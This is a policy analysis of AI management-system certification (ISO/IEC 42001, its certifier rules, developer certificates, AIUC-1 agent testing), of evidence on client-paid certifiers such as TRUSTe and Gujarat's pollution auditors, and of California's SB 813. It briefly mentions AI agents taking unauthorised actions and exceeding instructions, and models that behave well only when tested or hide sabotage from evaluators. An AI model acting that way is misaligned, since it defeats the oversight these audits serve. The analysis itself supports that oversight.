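ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) defines a management system as the connected policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to pursue its aims. The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as those in ISO's standards for quality and information security.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
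| 4. Context | Decide what the system covers and whose expectations it must meet |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks, choose controls, assess effects on people and society |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself, have management review the system |
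| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

Clause 6 matters most for safety. It requires the organisation to consider how its AI could affect individuals and societies as well as the organisation itself. Its risk assessment method must give consistent results when repeated, and designated managers must formally accept any remaining risk. But the organisation writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard sets no upper limit on how much risk it can accept.

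As an invented example, suppose one developer accepts one unauthorised action per 100,000 agent tasks and another accepts one per 10 million. If each runs a million tasks a day, the first tolerates ten unauthorised actions a day and the second one every ten days. Both could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, provided they documented their criteria, measured against them and acted on the results.

The standard also uses "effectiveness" narrowly, to mean how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A firm that planned a weak safety test and ran it on schedule would be at least partly effective in this sense, even if the test prevented no harm.

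According to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025), Annex A adds 38 controls (measures that change a risk) under nine objectives. Snowflake, a certified data company, lists the nine topics in its guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023の解説*: AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with third parties.

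An organisation must compare its own controls with this list, but it does not have to adopt all of them. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", where it can leave out a control on the grounds that its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. Google Cloud states on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

The standard is flexible because it has to suit both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a laboratory that trains frontier models. A fixed list of controls would be excessive for one or too weak for the other. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes the approach as managing AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". This flexibility also means that two certificates can stand for very different levels of protection. A customer needs the statement of applicability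 as well as the certificate to know which level it is buying.

### How an organisation gets and keeps the certificate

Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that sells these audits, so his account of their benefits deserves some caution, but he describes the procedure clearly. In stage 1, the auditor reads the policies and other documents to see whether the organisation is ready. This usually takes one or two days. Stage 2 takes about one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the organisation does what its documents describe. The organisation must deal with any failures they find before it receives the certificate.

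The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor returns for a shorter surveillance audit, which focuses on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. A full audit then starts the next cycle. The surveillance audits give the certifier a regular chance to notice decline, whereas OSHA's safest workplaces could go three to five years without such a check. But a developer may release several models between visits.

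Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers also need to know who has checked the certifier. An accreditation body reviews a certifier's methods and the competence of its staff, watches it carry out an audit, and repeats the review every year. According to Sigman, one organisation claimed to be the first certified under ISO/IEC 42001 before the final text had appeared. An accredited certifier couldn't have supported that claim.

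### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), adds AI-specific rules to the general rules for companies that certify management systems. It appeared in July 2025, after Google and Anthropic had announced their first certificates.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource the certification work. It may teach public courses with generic content. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, though the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

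Each auditor needs four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. Auditors must also have taken part in at least three management-system audits or spent ten days on them in the past five years. The team as a whole must understand the technology in scope and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Because few people have audited AI management, a transitional rule lets team leaders count three information-security audits in place of three AI ones for up to two years after the year of publication.

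An auditor with one year of AI experience can probably check that a developer ran the tests in its plan and that someone with authority read the results, but is unlikely to be able to judge whether a sabotage test would catch a frontier model that was trying to hide its sabotage. The certifier can add specialists to the team, but the minimum requirements do not guarantee that anyone on it has worked on frontier models.

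Clients may also withhold confidential material from auditors, such as source code, raw data or records of how well their controls work. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any such material and decides whether it can audit the system adequately without it. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access. A client may therefore receive a certificate even though the auditors never saw the withheld material. This is reasonable for trade secrets that have little to do with risk, but an outsider who sees only the certificate can't tell what the client withheld.

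The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the organisation to label products, processes or services as certified. So under the certifiers' own rules, it is not a safety mark for a model.

### Which developers hold it, and for what

Google announced its certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). It now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. These are services that customers use, and the list gives them no assurance about the earlier training and testing of models at Google DeepMind.

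Anthropic (2025) announced its own certificate in January 2025. Schellman issued it, with accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic described it as independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks from its AI systems, including "rigorous testing and monitoring". The announcement does not give a detailed scope. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer products to a different page. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes the certificate without giving a scope. A buyer would need to read the certificate itself, available through Anthropic's Trust Center, to find out whether it covers, for instance, the company's internal use of unreleased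 models.

OpenAI's certification status is harder to establish. On its security page, under the heading "Our accreditations", OpenAI describes an ISO/IEC 42001 management system that covers its consumer and business products and its models. That would be the broadest scope of the three. But OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards under which its products are certified, but not this one. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has no column for it either. The certificate may be recent or apply to the company rather than to particular products. A company can also run a management system that follows the standard without being certified, so a customer should ask OpenAI for the certificate and the certifier's name.

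A certificate for a management system can easily be presented as a claim about a model, as happened at IBM, which is not among the nine developers in the AI Safety Index. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist correctly explain that Schellman certified the management system for IBM's Granite language models. But they also quote an IBM vice-president who calls Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar", although the standard sets no bar for models.

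Anthropic and Google both had certificates before they disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents in 2026. This doesn't show that their auditors made a mistake, because the standard assumes that things will go wrong and requires the organisation to find and correct the cause. The relevant test would be whether each company did so and whether its certificate covered the agents' work.

The scope of a management system can limit which managers are responsible for it, as well as what it covers. If the system covers only part of a company, ISO/IEC defines "top management" as the people who run that part. A cloud division can therefore meet the leadership requirements through its own managers, even if executives elsewhere in the company decide whether to release a dangerous model.

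### AIUC-1 and technical tests

A newer scheme, AIUC-1, tests the product as well as the management. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for businesses that sell or use AI agents. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some concern policies and records, much as in ISO/IEC 42001, while others call for outside testers to attack the agent and observe its behaviour.

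| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Technical tests by outsiders | Not required | Resistance to attacks, harmful or off-topic answers, invented facts, misuse of connected tools |
| How often | Audit every year, full audit every three years | Tests at least every three months, certificate renewed yearly |
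| Who assesses | Any accredited certifier | Auditors approved by AIUC, of which Schellman was the first |
| Who controls the standard | International standards committees | AIUC, which also sells insurance for AI agents |

Testing can show how an agent behaves under attack, which a management audit does not. Even a clean result leaves some risk, which buyers can estimate. If testers try 1,000 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Someone who tries 10,000 similar attacks might then succeed 30 times. This estimate assumes that real attackers use the same kinds of attack as the testers, but they have good reason to use different ones. The result also applies only to the agent as it was on the day of the test, and a company can change the underlying model or connect new tools the following week.

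AIUC's interest in insurance could make its standard better or worse. An insurer that pays for an agent's failures loses money if its tests miss them, so it has a stronger reason than an ordinary certifier to make the tests realistic. It also learns from claims which failures are common, and can revise the tests accordingly. But AIUC earns more when more companies seek certificates and buy insurance, and a demanding standard would turn some of them away. Its incentive to be strict also weakens if other insurers carry most of the losses.

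Even an insurer that carried all the losses would care mainly about harm that leads to a claim, such as when a chatbot falsely promises a customer a refund. If an agent contributed to a disaster far larger than the policy limit, most of the harm would fall outside that concern, because the insurer's loss stops at the limit. AIUC-1 is therefore best suited to the frequent, moderately expensive failures of business software, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap it leaves for severe ones.

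### Selection and improvement in older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its basic design with older standards for quality, the environment and workplace safety, which researchers have studied for decades. Those researchers have tried to separate selection, in which good firms are more likely to seek a certificate, from improvement, in which the work of getting and keeping the certificate makes a firm better.

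*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines whether safer workplaces are more likely to obtain certificates and whether they become safer afterwards. It covers OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001, and combines records from large certification companies with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Workplaces that obtained certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others in their industries. After certification, their cases fell by about another 20 per cent relative to similar workplaces without a certificate.

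An example with invented injury rates, per 100 workers a year, shows how the two effects add up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertified workplace | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Similar workplaces that never certify | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Workplaces that certify | 3.0 | 2.4 |

A buyer who compares certified workplaces with the average workplace after certification sees a gap of 1.6, of which 1.0 comes from selection and 0.6 from improvement. The whole gap is useful to the buyer, but a government that required every workplace to certify could expect at most the 0.6 improvement, and firms forced to certify may well improve less than volunteers.

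This is the most useful of the older studies because it measures the harm the standard is meant to prevent. Its main weakness is that the injury figures come from employers' own records, which certified employers may keep differently. Better record-keeping would normally turn up more injuries and hide part of the improvement. Pressure to protect the certificate would lead employers to record fewer injuries, making the improvement look larger than it was.

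Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) found a similar improvement for ISO 14001, the environmental standard. *Covenants with Weak Swords* covers more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their toxic emissions more than the others. The result held after Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that facilities already becoming cleaner were more likely to get certified. The "weak sword" refers to the standard's weak enforcement, since it requires outside audits but doesn't make facilities publish the findings. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, so the study is mildly encouraging evidence that unpublished audits can still have some effect. However, the adjustment for facilities' choice to get certified depends on assumptions that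 the data can't fully test, and facilities reported their own emissions.

David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared adopters of ISO 9001, the quality standard, with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. *Quality Management and Job Quality* reports that adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching makes simple selection a less likely explanation but can't rule it out, since a company may adopt ISO 9001 because it has just won a large customer who insists on it.

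The small change in injuries is unsurprising because the standard concentrates on product quality. As BP's refineries had shown, good management of one thing need not extend to another. A developer could use ISO/IEC 42001 mainly to manage privacy and biased decisions, which many business customers ask about, and gain little protection against agents that exceed their instructions.

### When the certificate and daily work come apart

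An average improvement can also hide large differences between certified firms. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) combined a survey of ISO 14001 facilities in the United States with data on their environmental performance. All the facilities had passed an audit, but only some had built the standard into their daily work. Those that implemented it well improved more than those that implemented it poorly.

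The auditors had evidently accepted both firms that use their management system and firms that maintain it for the auditor. An audit that samples records and interviews for a few days each year can miss the difference, especially when the firm knows the date. Suppose injuries fall by 35 per cent at the half of certified firms that use their system and by 5 per cent at the other half. The average reduction is 20 per cent, but a buyer who expects that reduction from any one supplier will be off by 15 percentage points.

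Aravind and Christmann's finding suggests that the standard may help a firm that takes it seriously, even if the average effect is weak. Even where the more favourable studies find a strong average effect, later adopters may not improve, because they may be responding to customers' demands rather than to a problem they want to solve. But the survey relied partly on facilities' descriptions of their own practice, and a well-run facility may both implement the standard better and cut pollution faster for other reasons.

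### Why the results may not carry over to AI

A certificate separates careful firms from careless ones only under Spence's condition, that careless firms find it too costly to be worth getting. For ISO/IEC 42001, the cost may depend more on a firm's existing paperwork than on its care. Sigman notes that a company that already holds the information-security certificate can reuse its procedures for risk assessment, internal audit and incident response. He also reports that Microsoft requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, which gives careless suppliers a stronger reason to get it too.

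ISO/IEC 42001 certification barely distinguishes the leading AI developers from one another. Anthropic and Google both hold it, and OpenAI says it follows the standard. A buyer choosing between them would learn more by comparing scopes and excluded controls than by checking who is certified.

Improvement depends on knowing which remedies work, and AI developers only partly have the knowledge that factories have. Engineers have long known that guards on machines prevent injuries and that filters reduce emissions. A management system helps by making a firm apply these remedies every day and notice when someone stops. For the most severe AI risks, developers don't yet know which remedies work. If a test can't detect a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, a management system will make the company run an ineffective test more reliably.

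A factory with 50 injuries a year can also change a procedure and see within a year or two whether injuries fall. Catastrophic AI accidents are too rare to give a developer the same feedback. A developer's models change much more between audits than a paint shop does, so last year's evidence may concern a system that no longer exists.

These objections are weaker for common failures such as leaked personal data, unfair decisions about job applicants, and agents that delete the wrong files. Such failures happen often enough to be counted, developers have some remedies that work, and routinely tracing each failure to its cause should help. It is reasonable to expect ISO/IEC 42001 to reduce these failures somewhat at companies that apply it seriously. Nobody can yet measure the reduction, because the standard is less than three years old and AI developers have no equivalent of the injury records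 that employers must keep.

Laws on AI may increase the demand for certificates before such evidence exists. European standards bodies have adopted the standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, appeared in May. But a certificate does not by itself establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. Sigman points this out even though his firm would profit if a certificate were enough.

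## What happens when the certified party pays

Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 may not advise the companies they audit, but each company chooses and pays its certifier. Most other certificates work the same way. A certifier that turns away many applicants loses their fees, and a reputation for strictness may deter others from applying. Edelman (2006) pointed out that companies issuing website seals earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal. Researchers have measured how well certifiers and auditors performed under this arrangement in two markets, website privacy seals and pollution audits in India. In India, they also changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effect on pollution.

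### TRUSTe's privacy seals

A group of companies founded TRUSTe in the 1990s, hoping that private certification would make government rules on online privacy unnecessary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, endorsed such seals in 1999. Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and usually displayed its seal where visitors registered or paid. To qualify, a site had to publish a privacy policy, describe its own practices to TRUSTe and take part in a complaints process.

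Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, reports that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. An earlier version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), explains that he measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived there. It also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

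He matched these results with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most visited sites. He also looked at BBBOnLine, a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

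A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In symbols, where s means that a site has the seal and t that it is trustworthy, the condition is

P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

TRUSTe failed this test because about 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

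Certified sites may look worse because they tend to be complex, and a complex site can fail an automated test in more ways than a simple one. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant. His coefficients imply that certified sites in this group were roughly one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

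### Adverse selection

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the applicants a scheme least wants are the keenest to join. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so a dishonest site could get the seal about as easily as an honest one. The dishonest site probably also had more to gain, since a well-known shop already has its customers' trust. The seal therefore didn't meet Spence's condition for a useful signal, which is that bad firms must find it too difficult or expensive to get.

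TRUSTe rarely removed members, either. Edelman cites company documents showing that it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Direct Revenue, a member in January 2006, made advertising software known to install itself without consent and to disguise itself as a printer driver when users tried to delete it.

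Old membership lists suggest that the mix of members got worse. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 1.8 per cent of the 1,467 members in January 2000 were, and 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 5.4 per cent in the table is higher, presumably because it covers only popular sites.) The 1998 figure is weak evidence, because 28 average sites would have had about an even chance of including no bad ones. The later rise is more convincing, though Edelman had to assume that sites which behaved badly in 2006 had always done so. If some of them got worse after certification, the result would reflect weak supervision as well as adverse selection.

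TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it caught the worst applicants. A better defence is that the seal concerned privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor looked mostly for spam and spyware. A site could send its members hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He was probably right, so his study is better evidence about the seal's value to visitors than about whether members followed the rules.

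### The recertifications that TRUSTe skipped

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe in a case that offers more direct evidence of poor checking. TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year, but according to the complaint it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a nonprofit. It had become a for-profit company in 2008, but some certified sites still described it as a nonprofit.

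TRUSTe (2014) answered that the missed reviews were for clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10 per cent of the annual reviews due. The explanation is plausible but hardly reassuring, because a client who has signed up for several years won't leave over a missed review, and the certifier saves money by skipping it.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014). That is less than $200 for each missed review, though the bad publicity may have cost more. The FTC (2015) then approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process. Because the order targets false claims about checking, a certifier that promised very little checking and did what it promised would not violate a similar order.

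### Choosing between a strict and a lenient seal

In 1999, before Edelman collected his data, Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a monopoly certifier can earn the most by revealing very little. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to customers, evenly spread, and customers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. The certifier can pass every product and charge each firm just under 50, the average value, because firms would rather pay than have customers assume the worst. If it published each product's exact value instead, its best flat fee would be 50, but only the better half of firms would pay, so its revenue would fall by about half. If some products are harmful, the certifier earns more by excluding them, so its certificate shows only that a product meets a minimum standard. Edelman noted that TRUSTe's low standards fitted this prediction.

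In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal more information. But competition also allows certifier shopping, in which a firm looks for the certifier most likely to approve it. In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's 2006 model, the owner of a product picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will still convince users. Because users understand how lenient each certifier is, the owner of a weak product needs a tougher one than the owner of a strong product does.

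Many real customers can't tell one seal from another, and this can reverse the pattern. In an example with invented numbers, a seal brings a firm extra business worth 50 if all its customers trust it. A strict certifier charges 20, passes every careful firm and fails nine careless firms in ten. A lenient certifier charges 10 and passes everyone. Firms pay the fee whether or not they pass. Informed customers trust only the strict seal, while the rest trust both. The table shows a firm's expected profit from each seal.

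| Share of customers who are informed | Careful firm, strict seal | Careful firm, lenient seal | Careless firm, strict seal | Careless firm, lenient seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | −15 | 40 |
| Half | 30 | 15 | −15 | 15 |
| 90 per cent | 30 | −5 | −15 | −5 |

If no customers are informed, even careful firms buy the lenient seal because it is cheaper, and the strict certifier has no clients. If half are informed, careful firms buy the strict seal and careless firms buy the lenient one, so the lenient seal identifies exactly the firms to avoid. If 90 per cent are informed, careless firms stop buying certification. Careful firms switch to the strict seal at 20 per cent, and careless firms drop out at 80 per cent. In the wide range between, a lenient certifier can stay in business by selling to careless firms that use its seal to attract uninformed customers.

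TRUSTe and BBBOnLine look like a milder version of the middle row. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it had about three dozen privacy rules and required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones. Its better record rests on only three untrustworthy sites, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the favourable result holds among complex sites, but his table shows a negative coefficient there, which is also not significant. The evidence that BBBOnLine picked better sites is therefore much weaker than the evidence that TRUSTe picked worse ones.

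### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and must renew their approval every two years. They may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and they can lose their approval for filing a false report.

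Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and randomly put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
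| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common fund, 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 per cent of the readings without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, and 40,000 or 35,000 for the rest |

Under the usual arrangement, the fee often didn't cover an honest audit. Proper measurements at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably skipped some of them. To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of the factories audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

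The auditors' reports were badly wrong. For airborne particles, auditors put 93 per cent of these factories within the legal limit, and 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in 2010 worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

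About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules strongly affected the average, and limiting the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. These factories also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or had utilities cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times.

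### Why nobody knows which change did most

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed a different group for each change, such as one with only random assignment and another with only the common fund, and 473 factories were too few for that. The changes also depend on each other. A higher fee without checks might go back to the factory as a discount or a bribe. Checks would do less good if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business.

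Auditors under the new rules already reported more pollution in the first year, before the bonuses began, so the other three changes together had some effect. When the bonuses started at the beginning of 2010, reported pollution at the factories these auditors checked rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This suggests that the bonuses helped too, but it isn't experimental evidence, because it assumes that nothing else changed for only one group at that time.

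The regulator has since adopted part of the package. 3ie, which funded the study, says that the regulator approved changes in 2012, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's 2015 guidelines require random assignment. If the other parts produced most of the effect, random assignment alone may achieve less than the experiment did.

### When client payment works tolerably

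Defenders of client payment argue that a certifier with a reputation to protect won't risk it for one fee. Even in Gujarat, some evidence supports this. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared 17 auditors whom factories had hired in the usual way. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, and the worst were off by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were about right. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged 12 per cent more than those at the 25th, although with so few auditors this could be chance. Factories with the more accurate auditors also faced 22 per cent fewer costly penalties.

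The researchers suggest that cleaner factories pay for a trusted auditor to show the regulator that they are clean. This worked because the regulator, like the informed customers in the example, knew which auditors were good. But a good reputation only created a niche for honest auditors, and most of the market stayed dishonest. The difference in penalties didn't shrink when the researchers allowed for how much pollution the regulator had found at each factory earlier, so a respected auditor may also partly shield a factory from scrutiny whether or not it is clean.

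Credit rating agencies had more valuable reputations to lose, and most are also paid by the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that reputation isn't enough without a regulator, even in a market with few competitors.

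The older management standards offer better evidence that certification can work when the certified party pays. Firms choose and pay their own auditors for these too, yet injuries fell after workplaces obtained safety certificates, and ISO 14001 holders cut toxic emissions more than other facilities. One likely reason is that some of these firms wanted to improve and could use an honest auditor's findings. Gujarat factories, by contrast, had to buy audits that could only get them into trouble, and website operators mainly wanted the seal.

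Legal liability is the other proposed safeguard, but its effect is mostly untested. Edelman suggested that a certifier should pay damages if it carelessly approves a bad site. TRUSTe's terms at the time forbade users to rely on its certificates. He noted that similar claims against rating agencies and financial auditors had produced mixed results.

Gujarat's rules on auditors' qualifications, rotation and loss of approval were similar to those for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and they did not prevent false reports. Accreditation bodies watch certifiers at work, which is more supervision than Gujarat's auditors usually had, but the company being certified still chooses and pays the certifier. Repeat measurement is also harder to apply to AI management, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer manages its risks well, while a second team can sample the same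 chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. Repeat measurement would work better for technical tests that a second laboratory could repeat, such as attacks on a fixed version of a model.

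## Independent verification of frontier AI developers

Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 on independent audits of AI developers. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California has set up a voluntary system and will later keep a register of auditors. Both states let the developer choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to file false pollution reports. The reliability of the audits will therefore depend largely on what the auditors are allowed to see and who checks their work.

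### How California's SB 813 changed

State senator Jerry McNerney's original bill, SB 813, offered developers protection in court. According to the official summaries of each version collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have certified AI models under its own plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise.

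That could have made a certificate very valuable. If certification cut a hypothetical developer's chance of losing a $500 million claim from 40 to 20 per cent, the certificate would be worth $100 million, and a careless developer would want it at least as much as a careful one. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the main safeguard against this was the attorney general's power to choose the certifiers.

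By June 2026 the bill no longer included the legal presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 1 July hearing, *SB 813* (2026), describes a seven-member state commission that would have written two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law already required, and an "advanced safety standard" would have covered systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, followed emerging best practices and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". Specially qualified auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would have assessed systems against the advanced standard.

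This was the closest California came to an official mark of best practice in AI safety. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported it as a credible way for developers to show they did more than the minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected to California defining what exceeded the minimum while Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes.

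Both business groups represent companies that would have had to deal with the new standards, but the Chamber's objection has some merit because, for the most severe risks, the commission would have had to define demonstrable outcomes that nobody yet knows how to measure. The legislature dropped the commission and both kinds of standard before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

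### What the signed law requires

The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO). An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't expressly forbid the agency from designating an applicant that falls short on one of these criteria.

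Independence here means that an IVO does not depend on the developer for its operations or management, and that the developer does not control its conclusions. The IVO may accept payment from the developer at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. These conditions rule out a bonus for a favourable report but do not stop the developer from hiring a different IVO the next year.

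The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. None of these grounds refers directly to how often an IVO's conclusions are wrong, although repeated mistakes could count as evidence of incompetence.

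Each IVO must submit an annual report to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and lists changes to its governance, funding and application details. It doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any developer or how many developers it assessed. Under an earlier version, IVOs would have reported on whether existing safeguards were adequate, which would have given legislators much more information.

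If someone claims in court that an AI system caused harm, an audit under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result. A developer could cite the audit in its defence, and the injured person could reply that the auditor had found problems that the developer ignored. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

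The law also states that it does not require any developer to hire an IVO and that California does not endorse any AI system. The agency must repeat the second point prominently on its website. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes him as saying that the law delivers a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel "by establishing independent, third-party evaluations", but it also calls the framework voluntary. Businesses could already seek independent testing, as CIO Dive notes, and the law adds a state designation for some of the testers.

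The original bill might have attracted careless developers because it offered them so much. The final law has the opposite problem, because a developer gains little from an IVO's assessment unless customers, insurers or courts come to value it. That will depend on decisions the agency still has to make, such as how much expertise is enough, which financial ties disqualify an auditor and which standards an audit should follow. Its working groups on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets a deadline for the criteria but none for designating the first IVO. If the agency designates one in 2028, the first annual reports will arrive in 2029.

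### A register of auditors

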